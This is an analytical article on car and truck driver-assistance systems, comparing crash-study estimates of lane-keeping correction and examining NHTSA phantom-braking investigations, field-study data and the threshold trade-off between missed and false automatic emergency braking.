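| Drift speed | Angle to the lane | Time to lane crossing | Where the drift stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.6° | 1.7 s | 0.41 m inside the line |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.2° | 0.8 s | 0.14 m inside the line |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.1° | 0.5 s | 0.5 m over the line |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.1° | 0.3 s | 1.75 m over the line |

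The correction can easily stop a slow drift, but at a drift speed of 1.5 m/s it may not keep the car on the road unless there is a wide shoulder. A warning does worse, because the car keeps drifting while the driver reacts. If a driver with a reaction time of one second gets the warning at the same point, the car crosses the line before the driver reacts at any drift speed above 0.5 m/s.

Lane centring, which steers continuously, should prevent most drifts from starting, but it also gives the driver less to do.

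The European Union has required an emergency lane-keeping system in new types of car since July 2022 and in nearly all new cars since July 2024. The system must warn the driver and correct the car's path, and the correction has to work at speeds from about 70 km/h on roads with visible markings. The system must turn on every time the driver starts the car, and switching it off must take more than one action, though the driver can always override it.

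### What the crash records show

PARTS compared cars that had one of three packages of lane features with cars that had none of those features. These are the reductions in single-vehicle road departures, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Package | All crashes | "Moderate or worse" injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
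| Warning and correction | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, correction and centring | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

The effect of a warning alone can't be distinguished from zero at any level of injury. Correction seems to help a little, and more in crashes that injure someone. Adding centring makes no clear difference, since the intervals with and without it overlap almost completely.

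These estimates depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. The raw counts in the PARTS study of January 2025 imply a reduction of 32% for cars with warning and correction, and 40% for cars that also have centring. Adjusting for driver, road and vehicle shrinks these to 5% and 4%. An error of 5% in the adjusted ratio would therefore eliminate the benefit or double it.

The control crash is also a worse basis for comparison here than it was for AEB. Drivers mostly get hit from behind in traffic, while road departures, as PARTS acknowledges, are relatively more common in rural areas with higher speed limits. A driver who spends more time on empty country roads therefore has more chances to run off the road and fewer to be struck by another car. If AEB makes a car more likely to be struck from behind, that also inflates the apparent benefit of lane correction, because cars with one system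 usually have the other. A 5% rise in such crashes would be enough to explain the whole 5% reduction.

PARTS included sideswipes and head-on crashes in its 2022 study but left them out of its 2025 studies because police reports don't show which vehicle left its lane. Scharber (2024) compares the 2022 results with a University of Michigan study of GM cars, a study of Toyota cars and her own analysis of fatal crashes in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, a report for NHTSA. All of these studies evaluate warning and correction together.

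| Study | Road departure | Sideswipe, same direction | Head-on or other opposite-direction crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS 2022, all crashes | 8% (5 to 12) | 5% (3 to 7) | 8% (4 to 11) |
| PARTS 2022, fatal or serious | 13% (−1 to 24) | −5% (−28 to 13) | −1% (−13 to 10) |
| GM, all crashes above 30 mph | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| GM, injury crashes above 30 mph | 22% | 9%, not significant | 2%, not significant |
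| Toyota, all crashes | 9% (1 to 16) | 6% (−3 to 13) | −4% (−67 to 35) |
| Scharber, fatal crashes | 24% (2 to 42) | 1% (−47 to 34) | 33% (11 to 49) |

For sideswipes, none of the results for injury or fatal crashes differs significantly from zero. This may be weak evidence about the systems, because the samples are small and the method dilutes any effect. Of 100 cars involved in sideswipes, perhaps 50 drifted and the other 50 were hit by a drifting car. If correction prevented 10% of the drifts, the count would fall from 100 to 95, and the study would report a 5% reduction.

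Scharber's 33% for opposite-direction crashes stands out, but she is cautious about it because the cars with lane correction in that sample also had AEB, which could have made some head-on crashes survivable by slowing the car before impact. In a small sample of cars with AEB but no lane correction, she found 16% fewer fatal opposite-direction crashes, with an interval from −40% to 49%. If the 16% reduction is real, about half of the apparent benefit of lane correction would come from AEB.

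Older research was more favourable to warnings. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018), an IIHS study of crashes from 2009 to 2015, found that cars with a warning had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes combined. They had 21% fewer such crashes with injuries, though that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also had 86% fewer fatal crashes, but there were too few deaths to adjust that figure for who was driving. No warning could plausibly achieve a reduction that large, and it probably reflects chance and the kind of driver who bought the option. Differences between drivers may also explain some of the 11% reduction, since PARTS later found almost no benefit from warnings alone.

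One estimate for correction is far higher than the rest. *Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Support* (Dean and Riexinger, 2022) reports a 60% reduction (±16 points) for correction, but only 3% (±32 points) for warnings. Scharber left this study and two others out of her comparison because such studies had fairly small samples or did not control for confounding factors.

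### Which crashes count as lane departures

The studies disagree partly because they count different crashes. PARTS includes cars that ran off the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over while going straight or rounding a bend. A car that slides off an icy bend can meet that definition, although the driver never drifted and a steering correction would not have helped. The GM study leaves out rollovers and low-speed roads. Scharber leaves out crashes that involved loss of control, a swerve to avoid a collision, a snowy road or a speed limit below 40 mph. Dean and Riexinger leave out cars that were already sliding or spinning, and cases where the driver may have meant to change lanes.

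The estimates increase roughly with these exclusions, from 5–8% in the PARTS studies to 15% for GM, 24% for Scharber and 60% for Dean and Riexinger. If only a third of the crashes in the PARTS data began as drifts, a correction that prevented 15% of those crashes would prevent 5% of the total. This is probably an important part of the explanation, but the comparison is loose because the studies also differ in carmaker, crash severity and sample size, and the two highest estimates come from the weakest data.

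USDOT's *A simulation study shows that automated steering assistance applications can reduce lane departure crashes* (2017) summarises research that predicted a 51% reduction if every car in a departure crash had automatic steering correction. The prediction concerns departures that the simulated system could act on, and a simulation may leave out drivers who have turned the system off.

But definitions can't explain the whole gap. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports on a newer University of Michigan study of GM cars from 2020 to 2024, in which lane correction reduced injury crashes by 14% and AEB reduced them by 57%. The gap is narrower than in the PARTS data, but AEB's reduction is still about four times as large.

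### Other explanations

Many owners switch their lane systems off, and the crash studies don't identify which ones. If only half the cars in the PARTS data had correction switched on, as in the earlier IIHS observations, a 5% average benefit would imply 10% for the cars that used it, still far below the 49% for emergency braking. The true figure could be higher if the drivers who drift most also tend to get annoyed and turn the system off. But newer systems seem to stay on more often, and PARTS found no significant change in effectiveness between cars from 2015–2019 and those from 2020–2023.

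Minimum activation speeds matter less. Scharber reports a sales-weighted average of 36 mph (58 km/h) for 2023 models. Of the roughly 6,100 fatal road departures a year in her data, 77% happened where the speed limit was at least 40 mph. If correction were unavailable in the other 23%, and half of owners had switched it off, the PARTS figure of 5% would correspond to about 13% where it was available and on. When Scharber added roads with limits of 30 and 35 mph to her sample, her estimate fell only from 24% to 23%.

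Missing or worn markings might explain some of the gap, but the crash data provide little evidence about them. PARTS had no information about whether a road had lines or what condition they were in. Scharber's estimates are 29% for urban roads and 21% for rural ones, which is what we would expect if rural markings are worse, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Her estimate rose slightly when she included roads covered with snow, slush or dirt, although we would expect it to fall. This added only 43 vehicles, too few to show that cameras work in snow. In August 2026, PARTS reported that cars with lane features were overrepresented in road departures on roads with three lanes or with five or more. More complicated markings might be the reason, although PARTS stresses that the finding is an association and not a measure of effectiveness.

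Weak correction should matter most on bends. At 100 km/h, a bend with a radius of 300 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 2.6 m/s². If the driver doesn't steer at all, a system limited to 0.5 m/s² can't follow the road. But when Scharber restricted her sample to straight roads, her estimate stayed at 24%. Perhaps most drivers who drift on a bend are still steering somewhat, or the systems are stronger than in this example. The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial difference.

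Some drivers are in no state to take over. About 40% of drivers in the fatal road departures Scharber studied had alcohol recorded, compared with 3% of drivers who were struck from behind. If correction worked only for sober drivers and prevented 24% of crashes overall, alcohol would be involved in about 52% of the remaining crashes among equipped cars. The actual share was 38%. This suggests that correction does not fail specifically with drunk drivers, though we would also expect a similar share if correction helped nobody.

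A more basic problem is that a sleeping driver needs repeated corrections. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide has 1.8 metres to spare. If a correction leaves it moving back across the lane at 0.2 m/s, it reaches the opposite line nine seconds later. Even if each correction works 95% of the time, the chance that ten in a row work is only 60%. Correction gives a drowsy driver some time to wake up, but it may do little for one who has lost consciousness.

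### When the correction is wrong

At roadworks, a crew may paint temporary lines without fully removing the old ones, and software that follows an old line will push the car out of its proper lane. The software can also mistake a seam of tar or a wet strip in low sun for a line. Even when it detects the line correctly, it can mistake a deliberate move for drifting. If a driver moves over to give a cyclist room and doesn't signal, the correction can push the car back towards the cyclist.

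At the same sideways acceleration as before, 0.5 m/s², a wrong correction moves the car 0.25 metres sideways in the first second and leaves it drifting at 0.5 m/s, which the driver then has to cancel. That is harmless in the middle of a wide lane, but could be enough to hit a cone or a mirror in a narrow one.

Carmakers limit this harm by keeping the correction weak and easy to resist. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, caps the force a driver needs at the wheel to override it at 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. But a confused or half-asleep driver can override a helpful correction just as easily. More steering force would stop faster drifts, as the earlier table implies, but it would also make every mistaken correction more dangerous.

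The crash figures already include some of this harm. If a wrong correction sent a car off the road, PARTS would count that crash against the system, so its 5% is a net effect. The estimate covers only road departures, so it would leave out a crash in which a correction pushed a car into a cyclist.

### Braking and steering as emergency actions

AEB's measurement is easier because a gap that keeps closing at the same speed ends in a collision. A lane system measures the distance to a painted line, which drivers can cross safely to change lanes, pass a parked van or cut a bend on an empty road. Crossing is dangerous when there is a ditch, a tree or an oncoming car on the other side, and a system that only tracks lines doesn't detect those.

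Braking is also more often the right action than steering once the danger is real. It doesn't require choosing a direction, and even when it comes too late to prevent a crash, it reduces the impact speed. Kopetz's overtaking driver and a driver with a truck close behind are exceptions, but such cases are probably a small share of those in which a car is about to hit another. A steering correction has to be in the right direction and of the right size. Steering left may save a car that is drifting off the right-hand edge of the road, but it may cause a head-on crash if the driver was avoiding something in the lane.

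Braking and lane correction also leave the car in different states. A car that has stopped behind an obstacle is fairly safe for as long as the brakes hold it there, which is close to what Simplex requires of a safety controller. After a lane correction, the car is still travelling at 100 km/h and needs someone to steer it. Some carmakers now try to address this by slowing the car to a stop in its lane if the driver does not respond to repeated warnings. The system steers to keep the car on the road for the few seconds it takes the brakes to stop it.

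## How often do these systems intervene for nothing, and with what harm?

American drivers blame AEB for several dozen crashes in which a car or truck braked without good reason. Such braking seems to be rare and is usually brief, but its exact rate is unknown. Complaints don't show how far the drivers travelled, and some of the best-known ones aren't about AEB. The two large studies that recorded both braking and mileage used systems that were on sale between 2013 and 2015.

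### Two kinds of phantom braking

Phantom braking is a false intervention by the checker only when AEB causes it. When cruise control or another automated feature causes it, the error is that of the complex controller, which was already controlling the car's speed. The driver is then the checker, and pressing the accelerator to stop the braking is a correct intervention.

NHTSA's inquiry into phantom braking by Teslas, which began in February 2022, concerned automated features, not AEB. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes complaints about cars that slowed while the driver was using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. The agency calls the alleged defect "separate and distinct" from AEB. The alleged defect occurred only while one of those features was on, whereas AEB monitors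 the road all the time and gives a sound and a visual warning when it acts.

Drivers typically said the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², compared with about 9 m/s² in an emergency stop. The cars did not stop completely or steer out of their lane, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

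By the time the inquiry closed, NHTSA and Tesla had reports on about 25,900 different cars, or 3.7% of those under investigation, and NHTSA had identified no collisions. A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose that the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way as the car in front, but a reaction time t later. If the car in front loses an amount of speed Δv, the gap between them shrinks by

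gap lost = Δv × t

With a reaction time of one second, the losses are:

| What the car in front does | Gap lost |
|---|---|
| Slows by 5 mph | 2.2 m |
| Slows by 20 mph | 8.9 m |
| Stops from 70 mph | 31 m |

A driver who follows one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres. Braking of the kind that Tesla owners described would use less than a third of it, while a full emergency stop would use all of it. If the driver behind is distracted and takes three seconds to react, 27 of the 31 metres are gone when the car in front slows by 20 mph. A truck needs a longer gap. By the stopping distances given earlier, a truck at 90 km/h needs about 53 metres to avoid hitting a car that makes an emergency stop in front of it.

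NHTSA found that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking. New incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the inquiry closed.

The fall in complaints is consistent with the updates having worked, but it is not strong evidence that they did. NHTSA also found that complaints coincided with public events, including a recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation. Complaints could have fallen partly because the subject was no longer in the news, or because owners had got used to the braking and stopped reporting it.

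NHTSA closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, without any action by Tesla. The agency considered the demonstrated hazard to drivers low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA adds that closing the inquiry is not a finding that the cars have no safety defect, and that it may act later. The absence of collisions is fairly reassuring about mild braking by cruise control, but it doesn't show that false interventions by AEB are harmless, because AEB can brake much harder.

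### The Honda investigation

NHTSA's investigations of AEB start with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can upgrade to an engineering analysis to study more closely how often a problem occurs and what its consequences are. One such analysis, EA24002, covers the Honda CR-V and Accord. According to CBT News, the agency began investigating these cars in February 2022 and later added model year 2022, bringing the total to about 3 million vehicles.

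Owners say the cars braked suddenly with nothing in their path. NHTSA counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. At least 46 of the injury incidents must have happened without a reported crash, and hard braking may have hurt some people directly, for example by throwing them against their seat belts.

Honda told the agency that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. That could explain some complaints. If the car ahead slows to turn off the road, AEB might brake just before that car clears the lane, and a driver who expected it to clear in time could easily think the system had braked for nothing. But many owners said that dealers either could not reproduce the problem or told them the braking was normal. If it was normal, understanding the system better would not have made the braking any safer for the driver behind.

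Honda's later explanation also weakens this defence. In *Product Update* (2026), a July 24 bulletin offering a software update, American Honda told dealers that "software programming issues" might cause unexpected deceleration. A week later it replaced that explanation with one describing an update to "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the car slows down. The update covers cruise control and a system that prevents road departures as well as AEB, so if complaints fall, it will be hard to tell which of the three functions was responsible for them.

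In *Product Update*, Honda's manager of recalls told dealers to expect owner notifications from late August (Blank, 2026). The update covers 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords. It includes only one of the later cars that NHTSA added to its investigation, the 2020 Accord. Honda issued it as a product update, not a safety recall, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed its investigation.

A class action over the same models went to trial in March 2026. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law. The verdict came before the July bulletin and concerned what Honda owed its customers, so it is little help in estimating how often the cars brake for nothing.

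Honda has a second unresolved problem, with the Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes an engineering analysis, EA25002, that began in January 2025 and covers an estimated 295,125 vehicles. The agency reviewed reports on 475 of them, including three that alleged a crash. The document's table lists three injury incidents, but its text mentions two. Honda again suggested that some owners had misunderstood the system, and owners again said that dealers had called the braking normal.

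### Volkswagen, Hyundai and two truck makers

EA24004 concerns the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers 101,066 vehicles and lists reports on 187 of them, one crash and four injury incidents. Volkswagen made the same argument as Honda about customers' understanding. As of March 2026, the CarComplaints page *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* listed the case as pending, with no recall.

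The Atlas case also shows that a vehicle under investigation may differ little from an ordinary one. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), which closes the earlier evaluation, also covers the 2018 model. Subtracting the 2019 figures from its totals leaves 77 reports for about 55,000 vehicles from 2018, or 1.4 per 1,000, compared with 1.9 per 1,000 for the 2019 model. The agency dropped the 2018 model because its rate was comparable to that of other Volkswagens, which suggests that models not under investigation also generate a small but steady number of these reports.

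Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles from model years 2025 and 2026 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Forward Collision Avoidance System May Activate Brakes Unexpectedly* (2026). Software in the front camera could make the car brake too early. Hyundai had found 376 reports from an 18-month period. In four of them, a vehicle following closely ran into the back of the Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. Dealers update the camera software free of charge, and Hyundai planned to write to owners on July 17.

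A recall puts more pressure on a carmaker than a product update does. Once Hyundai reported the defect, it could not legally sell new cars that still had it. It must also send the agency eight quarterly reports on the repairs, then three annual ones.

Heavy trucks have a higher share of serious reports. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes investigation EA25006, which covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler. Of its 347 reports, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death, though the death is unclear because the summary table lists one fatal incident but no fatalities.

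Daimler says that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce the truck's speed by only 5 mph. By the formula above, a driver behind would lose about two metres of following distance. Daimler's claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the crash reports, because truck operators are much more likely to report a crash than a moment of braking. But some early complaints described trucks that stopped completely in their lane.

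The trucks carried two brands of AEB. All three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. This is evidence that the choice of system makes a difference, since trucks of the same type and age probably do similar work. In November 2026, Land Line, an American trucking magazine, reported that the investigation was still active.

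Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a smaller recall for a more specific fault, covering more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks from model year 2027. The radar software fails to save its settings and returns to a default that gives the wrong position for the radar. The truck may then brake for a stationary or slow object in the next lane. Paccar, which makes both brands, had eight reports and no known injuries by November 4. It estimates that only 0.1% of the trucks have the fault. That would be about six trucks, so either some trucks produced more than one report or the estimate is slightly low. Dealers will update the software.

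Soon after that recall, NHTSA postponed its AEB standard for cars by two years, giving large manufacturers until September 2031 instead of 2029. The agency said the technology had not progressed as much as expected and it was uncertain whether the fleet could comply in time. The delay does not affect the recalls or investigations.

### Crashes per report

The table compares the Tesla inquiry with the AEB cases. Owners or manufacturers linked the crashes to the braking, but investigators have not established the cause of most of them.

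| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (not AEB) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, complaints to NHTSA only | About 3 million | 1,294 | 31 | 2.4 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 1.1 |
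| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Paccar trucks | Over 6,000 | 8 | Not stated | – |

The Honda row uses only complaints made directly to NHTSA because the total number of reports is confidential. The copy of the agency's summary in *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002* shows the total as "X,XXX". If that stands for a four-digit number, the 47 crashes from all sources amount to between 0.5 and 4.7 per 100 reports.

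The chance that a false intervention causes a crash is probably much lower than the figures in the last column, because a driver who gets hit from behind has more reason to complain than one whose car brakes for half a second on an empty road. Differences between rows may also reflect who sends in the reports. For example, Daimler itself supplied most of the truck reports, and its customers are mostly businesses.

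Dividing by the number of vehicles avoids part of this problem. The four groups of cars with AEB complaints had between 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per 100,000 vehicles. The Daimler trucks had 9.6, but trucks usually cover many more miles than cars, so their rate per mile may not be much higher. The 695,000 Teslas had no crashes, whereas at the Honda rate they would have had about 11. This supports the view that unwanted braking by cruise control was milder than false interventions by AEB, though the cars had been on the road for different lengths of time.

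Roughly 1% of American vehicles are accounted for by 3 million Hondas. Based on the IIHS's 2016 estimate, AEB on that share of vehicles would prevent about 7,000 police-reported rear-end crashes a year. The 47 alleged crashes accumulated over several years. Even if owners reported only one crash in a hundred, false braking would have caused far fewer crashes than AEB prevented. False braking could still cause a crash for someone who would otherwise not have had one, including someone in the car behind.

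The counts may also omit crashes like the one in Paris, which resulted from the driver's confused response to the braking. They don't include cases where an owner switches AEB off after it frightens them and later hits another car.

### Why complaints can't give a rate per mile

To calculate how often AEB brakes for nothing, researchers need the number of false interventions and the distance driven. Complaints provide neither.

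The estimated rate of false interventions depends almost entirely on the share that drivers report, which is unknown. If each of the 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports had travelled 12,000 miles a year for four years, together they would have covered about 14 billion miles, and the 475 reports would amount to one per 30 million miles. If drivers report one false intervention in 100, the true rate is one per 300,000 miles. If they report one in 1,000, it is one per 30,000 miles, which many drivers would cover in under three years.

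The number of reports doesn't equal the number of false braking events either, because NHTSA removes duplicates by vehicle identification number. A car that brakes falsely twenty times can count once. In the CR-V and Accord investigation, some owners had reported repeated failures. The number of complaints also depends on publicity, as the Tesla inquiry found, and on how easy it is to complain.

Without a recording of the road ahead, an investigator often can't tell whether a complaint describes a false intervention. The driver may have overlooked a real hazard, or cruise control may have applied the brakes rather than automatic emergency braking.

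### What instrumented trucks recorded

Video can settle many of these questions. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016), an NHTSA-funded Virginia Tech study of 169 truck drivers, recorded the road, the driver's face and every activation in 150 trucks. The researchers reviewed 6,000 activations of various types, including every case of automatic braking. The trucks had systems from two manufacturers, which the study calls Company A and Company B.

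| What happened when AEB acted | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| A crash, near-crash or similar conflict followed | 31% | 60% |
| There was a real object, but no need for evasive action | 68% | 13% |
| There was no valid object, or it was outside the lane | 0.4% | 27% |

Grove and colleagues call only the last category false. By that definition, almost none of Company A's interventions were false, compared with more than a quarter of Company B's. If a false intervention means braking with no real threat present, the second category counts as well. The totals are then about 68% for Company A and 40% for Company B, so which system has the higher error rate depends on the definition.

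Manufacturers and drivers may disagree most about the middle category. The sensors have correctly detected a vehicle, so an engineer could say the system worked. But the driver knows that the vehicle is about to turn off or that there is room to pass, and thinks the braking was pointless. Grove and colleagues found that activations in this category usually followed something the truck driver did, such as changing lanes, passing or following too closely. Activations before a real conflict were usually a response to another vehicle.

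Braking for no valid object was very mild on average. For Company A, it lasted 0.1 seconds and produced no deceleration. For Company B, it lasted 0.29 seconds at 0.15 g (about 1.5 m/s²), which slows a truck by about 1 mph. A following driver would hardly notice. A few severe cases could still have occurred, but the averages fit Daimler's claim that most false activations are short.

The study gives only rough upper limits on frequency. On average, drivers experienced automatic braking less than once per 11 hours, or about 390 miles at the trucks' average speed of about 35 mph. If 27% of activations had no valid cause, Company B's system braked for no valid object at most once per 1,400 miles. The corresponding limit for Company A is once per 97,000 miles. The true rates could be much lower.

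Warnings about stationary objects were far less accurate, with 98% false for Company A and 97% for Company B, often because of an overhead structure or an object on a bend. When the study began, truck AEB did not brake for stationary objects. Drivers received up to 2.5 of these warnings per 11 hours, so a truck that braked for every one could have braked falsely as often as every 160 miles. Newer trucks can brake for stationary objects, which requires much better filtering than the study's warnings had.

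The study provides less evidence on lane systems, since the trucks only warned of lane departures and did not correct them. Most of those warnings came when the driver crossed a line on purpose without signalling. Company B's trucks gave 14 lane warnings an hour, and about 65% of them, or roughly nine an hour, were of this kind. Such frequent unneeded warnings are probably why owners switch these systems off.

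When AEB acted before a real conflict, an alert of equal or lower priority had come first in 99% of cases. Unneeded activations had fewer earlier alerts. A system could therefore reduce unnecessary braking by treating a threat with no earlier alert as more doubtful, but it would then respond more slowly to a car that suddenly cuts in.

The equipment in this study is now old. NHTSA (2017) announced a second study with another 150 trucks and newer systems, including Detroit Assurance 4.0, one of the versions in the Daimler investigation. Recordings from those trucks would be much better evidence on Daimler's claim than complaints are.

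### What instrumented cars recorded

The best mileage data for cars come from *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018), a University of Michigan and General Motors study of 1,021 Cadillacs over nearly 12 million miles. The owners drove their own 2015 cars as usual for a year, and the cars sent a record whenever they braked automatically or strengthened the driver's braking.

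| Event | Rate per 10,000 miles | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|
| Any automatic braking or added brake force | 1.04 | 9,600 miles |
| The same, above 10 mph and for at least 0.16 seconds | 0.31 | 32,000 miles |
| Full automatic braking | About 0.005 | 1.9 million miles |

These events include correct interventions, so the rates are upper limits for false ones. At 12,000 miles a year, a driver would experience an event of any kind about every ten months and one of the longer events about every two years and eight months. Full automatic braking would occur about once in 160 years, though this estimate is based on only about six events.

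More than half of the events lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds and occurred at 10 mph or less, and drivers might not have felt them. Among the longer events, those with automatic braking alone slowed the car by only 0.5 mph on average. The system adds brake force only when the driver is already panic braking in response to something alarming, so most events with added force are probably not false.

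Flannagan and colleagues had no video, so they could not judge each event as Grove's team did. Instead, they looked for places where the system had acted more than once, since a bridge or metal plate that causes a false detection should do so repeatedly. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and parking lots where the car was moving slowly, and no two cars had events at the same place.

The study concludes that unwanted activations caused by particular locations are not a significant problem, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. About a thousand cars spread over 46 states would rarely pass the same bridge, so a bridge that triggered an unwanted activation in every one of these cars that passed it might appear in the data only once. The low overall rate is more convincing because it limits how common false interventions of any kind could be, wherever they happen.

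The Cadillac owners also kept the full system on for 96% of their driving time. If it had often braked hard for no reason, they would probably have switched it off more. However, GM employees co-wrote the study, and it covers only GM cars from one model year. Newer cars brake harder and respond to more kinds of object, which could make false interventions more frequent or more severe. Their sensors and software are also better, so it is hard to say whether false interventions are now a bigger or smaller problem.

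### Are cars with AEB hit from behind more often?

Crash records might show harm that drivers never link to AEB. If AEB makes cars brake unexpectedly, other drivers should rear-end them more often.

Cicchino's 2017 study for IIHS found some evidence that AEB can increase the risk of being struck from behind. It compared crash rates per insured vehicle for cars with and without optional safety systems. Cars with both forward collision warning and AEB struck the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles struck them from behind 20% more often. The rate of being struck from behind was 13% lower with a warning alone, and Volvo's low-speed AEB system was associated with a 12% lower rate.

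Even if AEB caused the whole 20% rise, it would still prevent more crashes than it caused. Suppose a group of cars without AEB would strike 100 vehicles from behind and be struck from behind by 100 others. With AEB, they would strike 50 and be struck by 120, so the total number of crashes would fall from 200 to 170.

The rise may have other causes. A count per insured vehicle doesn't adjust for distance, and people who paid extra for AEB may have driven more in heavy traffic. If they had 20% more exposure to rear-end crashes, AEB would have had no effect on how often they were hit from behind, and it would have reduced how often they hit others by 58% rather than the apparent 50%.

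Correct interventions could also increase how often cars are struck from behind. A car that stops just short of the vehicle ahead may still be hit by an inattentive driver behind. Without AEB, it might have hit the vehicle ahead first. An increase in these rear-end strikes therefore doesn't measure false interventions, and some of these crashes may have replaced worse ones.

Later studies don't settle whether automatic emergency braking causes more cars to be struck from behind, because most of them use that type of crash as the control. A 20% rise in such crashes would lower the crash reduction PARTS estimated from 49% to 39%, and the 43% reduction that IIHS found for pickups without using a control crash is consistent with either figure. PARTS regards its mileage-based results as support for the higher figure, which is a reason to doubt that the rise is as large as 20% in recent cars. A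 smaller rise could easily have gone undetected.

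## How should missed and false braking be traded against each other?

An engineer can make automatic emergency braking miss fewer crashes by setting it to brake on weaker evidence, but it will then also brake more often when there is no danger. With the same sensors and software, no change of setting reduces both errors. The best setting depends on how many false interventions come with each extra crash prevented, and on how often a false intervention hurts someone.

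### One threshold, two errors

Suppose the software gives every situation a threat score and brakes when the score passes a threshold. Real emergencies usually score higher than harmless situations, but the scores overlap because measurements are noisy and other drivers are unpredictable.

In an invented example, a car meets 10,000 harmless situations per million miles that the software has to judge, and 0.6 that would end in a rear-end crash. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the averages of the two curves are 3.09 standard deviations apart. If braking prevents every crash that the software detects, three possible thresholds give these results:

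| Threshold | False interventions per million miles | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes prevented per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 26% | 0.16 |
| Middle | 10 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Low | 100 | 78% | 0.47 |

At the middle threshold, the software classifies 99.9% of harmless situations correctly. But harmless situations are so much more common than emergencies that it still brakes falsely about 33 times for every crash it prevents, and 97% of its interventions are false. A driver might reasonably think such a car was unreliable, even though it prevented half of all rear-end crashes.

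Better sensors can reduce both errors because they move the two curves apart. If the distance between them grew by half a standard deviation, the system could prevent 69% of crashes with the same 10 false interventions, or still prevent 50% with fewer than two. Much of the regulatory dispute is about whether carmakers will improve their sensors in time to meet stricter rules or will have to lower the threshold instead.

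### The break-even condition

AEB prevents more crashes than it causes if

m × r > f × h

where r is the number of crashes per million miles without AEB, m is the share of them that AEB prevents, f is the number of false interventions per million miles, and h is the chance that a false intervention causes a crash.

With the illustrative values r = 0.6, m = 0.5 and f = 10, which match the middle row of the table, AEB prevents 0.3 crashes per million miles and causes 10h. It therefore prevents more crashes than it causes if h is below 3%.

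A system can pass this test and still have the wrong threshold. If h is 0.3%, the low threshold prevents 0.47 crashes per million miles and causes 0.30, a net gain of 0.17, while the middle threshold has a net gain of 0.27. To choose between them, an engineer should compare the extra crashes prevented with the extra crashes caused. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents another 0.17 crashes and adds 90 false interventions, which is worthwhile only if h is below about 0.18%.

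The same reasoning applies to a single decision to brake. If p is the probability of a crash and e is the chance braking would prevent it, braking reduces the expected number of crashes when p × e is greater than h. With e at 80% and h at 1%, the car should brake whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 1.25%. Jansson and Gustafsson's system waits until that probability is close to one. Crash reduction alone can't justify waiting that long, so the case for it has to rest on designers' other reasons, the law and driver acceptance.

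Driver acceptance also affects the number of crashes. In the example, the low threshold prevents 78% of crashes instead of 50%, but that gain would disappear if 36% of drivers became annoyed and switched the system off. The value of h also depends on following traffic and is close to zero on an empty road, so a car with a rear-facing sensor could in principle brake on weaker evidence when nobody is behind it.

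### Replacing the invented numbers

NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the crash rate r is about 0.67 per million miles. PARTS found a 49% reduction, which makes m × r about 0.33 per million miles.

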